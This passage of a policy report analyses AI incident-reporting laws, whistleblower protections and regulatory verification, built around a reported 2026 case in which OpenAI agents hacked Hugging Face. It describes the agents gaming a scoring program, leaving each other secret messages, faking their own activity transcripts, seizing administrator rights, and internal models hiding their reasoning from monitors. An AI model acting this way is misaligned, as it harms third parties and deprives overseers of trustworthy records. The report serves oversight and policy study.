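| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 | Yearly reports by that office | No automatic publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

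Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define the term identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For one unreported incident, California could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $1 million, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A company that has trained a model above the computing threshold but has annual revenue below $500 million must still report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

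An incident report to California can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

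SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own rules for testing, even if no reportable incident results. But the company writes those rules, and if they are vague, they are hard to break. The state's latest proposals would have officials set baseline standards instead, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

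### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

Three of California's four categories clearly do not cover the attack, because they require harm that did not occur.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
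| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; the law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one event | Far less harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

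An incident must meet all three conditions to fall into the fourth category. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions to steal test answers. But the agents might also have simply used every available means to complete the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported in August that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This made deception more plausible, because faking a log is much closer to deceiving a developer than exploiting a software flaw is.

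The attack probably meets the condition about testing, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed this test to measure the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment, not to find out whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company. The law can therefore cover incidents during other kinds of evaluation, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

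Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, so greater ability alone can't be enough to meet the condition. But the condition concerns increased risk and doesn't require any harm to have occurred. SB 53 also requires companies to manage dangers that include autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack involved both. A court could reasonably decide either way.

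The state took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson's statement is true but doesn't explain which condition of the fourth category the attack failed to meet. Snow spoke sixteen days before METR and OpenAI published the fullest accounts of what the agents had done.

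Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that the incident doesn't, the office has no report to review. Arnold and Llerena object that the duty to report applies only after a company has established deception or increased risk, which may itself require an investigation. They write that "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information".

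Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check how companies apply these conditions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An absence of published reports could mean that companies are complying and have had no qualifying incidents, or that they are ignoring the law.

### What the EU rules would have required

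The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with no finding of deception or catastrophic risk required. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due within four weeks of that report. A final report analysing the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures would have been due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

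OpenAI could have argued that the incident fell outside the EU rules. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, but OpenAI was testing it internally with its safety filters switched off and could say that this was research on a version no customer could use. The AI Office could reply that the exclusion does not cover a model that has already been released. The AI Office's argument seems stronger, and Sol's involvement alone would be enough to require a report.

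The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers began only in August. OpenAI may have filed an incident report even though none is public, since the AI Office would not normally publish one.

### Near misses and too many reports

California deliberately kept its categories narrow. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A narrow definition saves companies and officials a lot of paperwork. But reports are most useful before a disaster, and the state would probably hear about one that killed people even if no company had to report it.

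Requiring companies to report everything would make officials read many unimportant reports to find the few that matter. Suppose several developers' AI agents take 20,000 unauthorised actions in a year, of which 40 reveal a serious weakness. A rule limited to injuries might catch one of the 40, or none. A rule covering every unauthorised action would catch all 40, but officials would have to read 500 reports for each one that mattered. Reading all 20,000 at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for six people.

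The office could reduce the work by asking for one report per cause, so that a single report could cover all the agents' posts on the German wiki, for example. If the 20,000 actions had 200 causes, officials could spend ten hours on each report and need little more than one full-time employee. But the company would decide which actions belong together, and it could hide a new kind of failure among familiar ones. Officials could check by asking for a random sample of the original records, much as bank examiners sample shared loans.

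Arnold and Llerena would require a simple notice for a wide range of events and a detailed report only for the most serious ones. The duty would cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Companies could report many of these events periodically instead of within days, so that engineers could deal with the emergency first. A regulator with power to revise the list could remove types of event once experts understood them well.

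Triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, will therefore matter as much as the wording of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It predicts that incidents will become more frequent and consequential, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones. Michael Chen, one of its authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

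California is already considering a wider definition of critical safety incidents. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, asked for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that companies had recently reported. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

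The wider definition would probably do more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack within 48 hours of connecting it to its agents. A shorter deadline would have mattered more for the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, but only if the law had covered it.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Since the attack, they have called for the state to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring monitoring during training and testing. A monitoring requirement would also impose costs on OpenAI's competitors, so the proposal may not be a sacrifice for OpenAI, but that is not a reason to reject it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

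Even a wider definition would cover only frontier developers. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that open models and AI agents also need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. It also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but this helps only when someone outside the company notices one.

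### Reporting on internal use

SB 53 requires some information before anything has gone wrong. Large developers must submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries.

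Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments encourages companies to skip the assessments or do them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess risk from internal use. But each developer still decides how demanding its framework is.

A summary may also fail to reach the people who could use it. The law restricts access to office staff with a specific need to know. It lets officials share incident reports and certain employees' reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not list the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to such limits because unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security. The office itself may not be able to do much with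 a warning because, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

The state could also ask for more specific facts. Newsom's advisers want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would show the scale of the work without describing the methods, but regulators would learn little from it about supervision. To assess supervision, they would also need a figure such as the share of training changes that human experts review, a measure Charnock and colleagues proposed.

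Developers can object to reporting such figures even confidentially, because a government office holding every company's secrets would attract spies and a leak could show competitors where a company is investing. These are good reasons for officials to collect only what they will use, and to leave the most sensitive records at the company and inspect them there.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody is punished for discovering a problem. This might encourage honesty, but a regulator who doesn't know which company has the problem can't question it. Officials could also often guess the company, because there are so few frontier developers.

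### When the regulator asks

A regulator that can demand information doesn't have to rely on the company's view of what is reportable. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over the documents it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to check compliance. It can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Kodama and Chen quote a warning in the Commission's guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

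Even where a developer may lawfully stay silent about a bad test result, leaving it out of an answer to a request from the AI Office can be concealment. Detailed incident reports would help the Office decide what to request.

California has tried to get such information by subpoena. According to Xinhua, the state's lawsuit says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all of them. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's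 office.

The state's subpoenas apparently produced a total but not the details needed to interpret it. OpenAI may have had no duty to publish any of the incidents missing from its public list. The allegation that it withheld details from investigators is more serious because a subpoena is a legal demand. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

The complaint's heading cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The attorney general can therefore pursue claims about the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and for court orders to stop the alleged practices.

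Subpoenas are of little use if the evidence no longer exists. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt a compromised server in July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. A rule could require companies to copy such a server before repairing it, except in emergencies. Signatories of the EU Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

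### Prospects for a federal duty

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator.

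The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but not enough to make one likely soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto such a law. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

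SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow any federal reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, instead of the state's own. Congress could still override state laws with a weaker law.

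## Are employees of AI companies protected if they report?

If an AI company decides it doesn't have to report an incident, an employee who disagrees can go to the authorities herself. California, where most frontier developers are headquartered, bars the company from punishing her for reporting a violation of the law. If what she reports is dangerous but legal, her protection depends on her job and on how much harm the danger could cause.

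### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The promise would have lasted for life and covered criticism based on publicly known facts, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

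Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign its non-disparagement terms with nearly $2 million at stake, according to the advocacy essay *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) reports that the company later said it had voided the terms for all current and former employees.

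The thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 wanted an end to such promises. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for freedom to go public if those channels failed. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline would not by itself bring in a regulator or an independent organisation.

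In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements illegally penalised people who wanted to raise concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI was a private company, but the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers covers private companies too. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for severance agreements that made staff give up any whistleblower award.

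LawAI points out that the law did not change when OpenAI backed down, and that companies in most places can still demand broad confidentiality agreements. A court may refuse to enforce such an agreement against a whistleblower, but she can't be sure it will when she decides whether to report.

### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for reporting something she reasonably believes breaks a federal, state or local law. She can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. Employers also may not adopt rules that stop staff from making such reports.

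SB 53 adds protection for some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold from the incident-reporting rules applies here too. The model must also cause the harm in one of the ways the law lists:

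- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has similar duties and the power to investigate. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to that office may not be covered.

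Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This could help where staff know of a problem and leaders don't, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. But the attack on Hugging Face came less than seven weeks after the message board was first seen in late May, so a quarterly report could have come too late.

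An employee who reports may also need to reveal trade secrets. LawAI explains that federal law has given immunity for this since 2016, but only if the employee tells an American official or a lawyer in confidence, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who includes secret test data in a report about a danger that breaks no law has to rely on SB 53 instead. A law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, so lawmakers have a reason to limit such immunity.

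### Three employees and one dangerous test

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco finds that its unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a virus that could kill thousands of people. The company keeps using the model internally, which its vague safety framework allows and no law forbids. Three people think the state should know, and each tells California's attorney general: a researcher on the team that ran the test, a self-employed contractor who helped design it, and an engineer on the billing team who saw the result in a shared channel. The company then dismisses all three.

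| | The company has broken no law | The company has also falsely told the public that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Self-employed contractor | Protected by neither | Protected by neither |
| Billing engineer | Protected by neither | Protected by section 1102.5 |

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports such a statement is therefore reporting a breach of state law, and section 1102.5 protects every employee who does that. She is better protected if the company lied about the danger than if it said nothing about it.

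The contractor has the least protection because both laws cover only employees. A court might decide that he was really an employee, and if he worked for an agency, he could bring a claim against it under section 1102.5. Outside specialists do much of the testing of AI models, so the people these laws leave out may know a great deal.

Even the researcher could lose her protection if the weapon were a conventional explosive. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building such explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. It was discussing a draft of SB 53, but the enacted list of dangers doesn't mention conventional explosives either. Illinois has a broader rule that protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but most people who work on frontier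 models are in California.

American judges have also created some protection, usually by forbidding dismissals that violate a clear public policy. This might help the engineer, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether it will apply.

### Reporting to Brussels

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants and former staff, whatever their duties. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason.

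A whistleblower can report to the authorities without telling her employer first. She can also go public and keep her protection if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. Since November 2025, the EU AI Office has had an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets its staff send questions to the whistleblower.

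The researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but the directive probably doesn't protect her, because it works through the employment laws of the EU's member states. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law, not European law, and the federal immunity for trade secrets covers only disclosures to American officials. She could therefore have little defence if her employer dismissed or sued her for reporting a clear breach of the AI Act to Brussels, unless the conduct also broke an American law or met SB 53's test for danger.

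### What a stock-market listing changes

Employees gain further protection when their company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has done. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they tell only a manager. Employees of private companies can use the Dodd-Frank Act, but it protects them only if they have reported to the SEC. Under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, the Sarbanes-Oxley protection can also cover employees of a listed company's contractors.

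A company listed on a stock exchange must also regularly tell investors about important risks. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that offered its shares to investors, included "existential risks to humanity" among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Such a warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of possible security failures without disclosing one it had already found.

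If a publicly traded developer told investors that its models "could" evade control, and an engineer knew that one already had, she might reasonably report a suspected securities violation, but the fact would have to matter to investors. A frightening result from a small experiment might barely affect the share price, even if it were very important to a safety regulator.

### The pending federal act

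Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. Its main clauses would close most of the gaps in California's laws.

| Clause | What it would do |
|---|---|
| People | Cover current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Violations | Protect reports of breaches of federal law in developing or using AI, and of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
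| Security | Protect reports of weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology |
| Recipients | Protect reports to federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem |
| Retaliation | Forbid dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and similar treatment |
| Remedies | Let the person complain to the Labor Department, and sue if it has not decided within 180 days; offer reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
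| Contracts | Stop employers from making staff sign away these rights or take such disputes to private arbitration |

The clause on violations would add the most protection, because a company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any existing law. All three hypothetical employees could report the virus test to Congress without having to show that it could kill more than 50 people. They would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The company could still argue in court that keeping the model inside the building was an appropriate response.

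Double back pay would also reduce the financial risk of reporting. An engineer on $200,000 a year who won her case after two years without work would receive $800,000. But the act offers no reward for reporting itself, so it would do little for an employee who needs an incentive as well as protection.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

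### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

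OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its policies more than once. After they published a letter about their dismissals on 8 October, the company referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The Indian Express, 2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said the misconduct went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, but it has not published any details.

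The researchers gave three different accounts of what they had been told:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
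- Wang said that the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and, by her account, could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

In their letter, the researchers wrote that Wang had clicked on the email by accident and told an executive. They denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs and said that board members and senior executives had known of their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and allow open discussion with outside researchers. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees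 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Critics of OpenAI find the timing suspicious. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI had signed the White House accord on outside auditors only two days before the dismissals. The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits an investigation that happened to end that week. Some evidence favors OpenAI. Korbak had earlier posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he could say so, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog commentary by thezvi that is critical of the company. OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism for a time, though its attitude may have changed.

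Nobody has publicly proved either that the researchers committed serious misconduct or that OpenAI dismissed them for their warnings, and both could be true. Under California law, an employee must first show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason.

A court could test OpenAI's explanation against the company's records. The messages to METR would show what Korbak shared, and email logs would show how often Wang opened the inbox and for how long. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it would be especially informative to see how it treated other people who mishandled equally sensitive information. If they received only warnings, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

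Earlier dismissals raised the same problem of proof. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking information, after he had taken security concerns to the board. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she denied. In such cases, other employees may learn that a critic was dismissed but not why, and some will keep quiet to be safe.

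### Is talking to an approved evaluator protected?

An employee who gives information to an outside evaluator is probably not making a protected report under California law, even if her company hired the evaluator. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator such as METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company it evaluates, such as OpenAI. The federal act would not protect her report either, because its list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

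Korbak might therefore have a stronger legal argument based on the warnings he says he gave inside OpenAI. These could count as protected reports if he gave them to the right people and reasonably believed that losing the ability to monitor models created a catastrophic danger or broke the law. His job included talking to METR, so he had permission for some contact, but that doesn't establish what he was allowed to share.

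The uncertainty could make evaluators less effective. Suppose a company lets an employee answer an evaluator's questions about one incident, and she remembers a worse one the evaluator hasn't asked about. If she could be fired for mentioning it, she will probably wait to be asked, and the evaluator may never know to ask. The three researchers urged OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

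Clear company rules would help, but the company could change them. A law could instead treat disclosures to an approved evaluator as protected reports, if the evaluator keeps trade secrets confidential and is allowed to pass signs of serious danger to the regulator. Companies would still need to be able to punish someone who used the evaluator as an excuse to leak unrelated secrets, so the law could protect only disclosures that are relevant to safety and made through a secure channel.

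### Public resignations and anonymous sources

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and published an essay in *The Atlantic* criticising its culture. He argued that the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

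A regulator can do little about criticism of a company's culture, because excessive optimism isn't illegal. But knowing Robinson's name and job makes his essay much more useful. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, so he would know who had objected, which tests had run late and which drafts to request. A regulator could interview him, then compare the drafts and original test results with what OpenAI published. A confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse him from answering a subpoena.

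Anonymous sources can say more about current work but are harder to question. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported on 24 November that human control was falling dangerously far behind the power of AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control.

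OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply shows how often models misled their monitors or how serious the consequences were.

Two dozen sources make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the problem, but they could be describing the same few tests. A regulator could check by ordering both companies to preserve and hand over the records of every test since the summer in which a model concealed its reasoning. The records should show what the model did, who saw the result and whether the company kept using the model. California could also compare the records with the confidential summaries of internal risk that the companies file under SB 53.

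After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. If they testified in public, their employers would learn who they were. A congressional committee could question them in private first and use what they said to decide which records to demand.

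## How much can a regulator verify without taking the company's word?

An employee can tell a regulator which records to ask for, but the company still supplies those records and can leave some out. Three outside researchers faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when they went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Unlike a regulator, they had no legal powers, but their report shows in unusual detail how much an outsider can check inside an AI company.

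### Six days at OpenAI

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test contributed to the misconduct. That question was fair because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs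 cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the answer also puts part of the blame on a test that other people designed.

The agreement left out the questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI most. The team could not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also could not examine the agents' earlier message boards or their attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July, although OpenAI disclosed both at a security conference in August.

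The team received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which it pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also received about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not test the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

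The investigation team had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly wanting to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. This changed the usual explanation of the attack, which was that the agents wanted the answers to their tests. However, the team had no time to check the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. It found no agents that had tried to warn a human, and at most six that had considered it.

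METR thinks a deeper investigation would need to search the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could also remove parts of that data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

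### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked entries. A transcript lists each command an agent gives and the result. Some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, the listed command should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The team found only small, obvious trials like this one, but noted that more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

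The message board could also have been altered. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. The team saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, so it thought major changes were unlikely.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team found no sign that Sol had lied to protect other agents, but was not confident it would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to another developer's model and having people check a random sample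 of each model's conclusions.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This makes it hard to suppress an important fact secretly, though readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

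The report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where commenters disagreed about the result. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could cut the text and refuse to let the investigators in next time. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. Another thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved inadequate.

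METR concedes part of the criticism. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the team did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. He still calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

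The report describes 700 of OpenAI's agents attacking another firm and lists the gaps in its own evidence, so the critics go too far if they mean that OpenAI dictated the findings. But METR's admission shows that refusing a fee does not make an investigator fully independent. If she needs the company's permission to return, she has a reason to be tactful. A regulator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason.

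### What a random sample can show

A regulator will rarely have time to read everything, and sampling is the usual answer. Suppose a fraction p of a company's records shows a problem, and the regulator reads n of them at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so:

Pr(the sample misses every problem) = (1 − p)ⁿ

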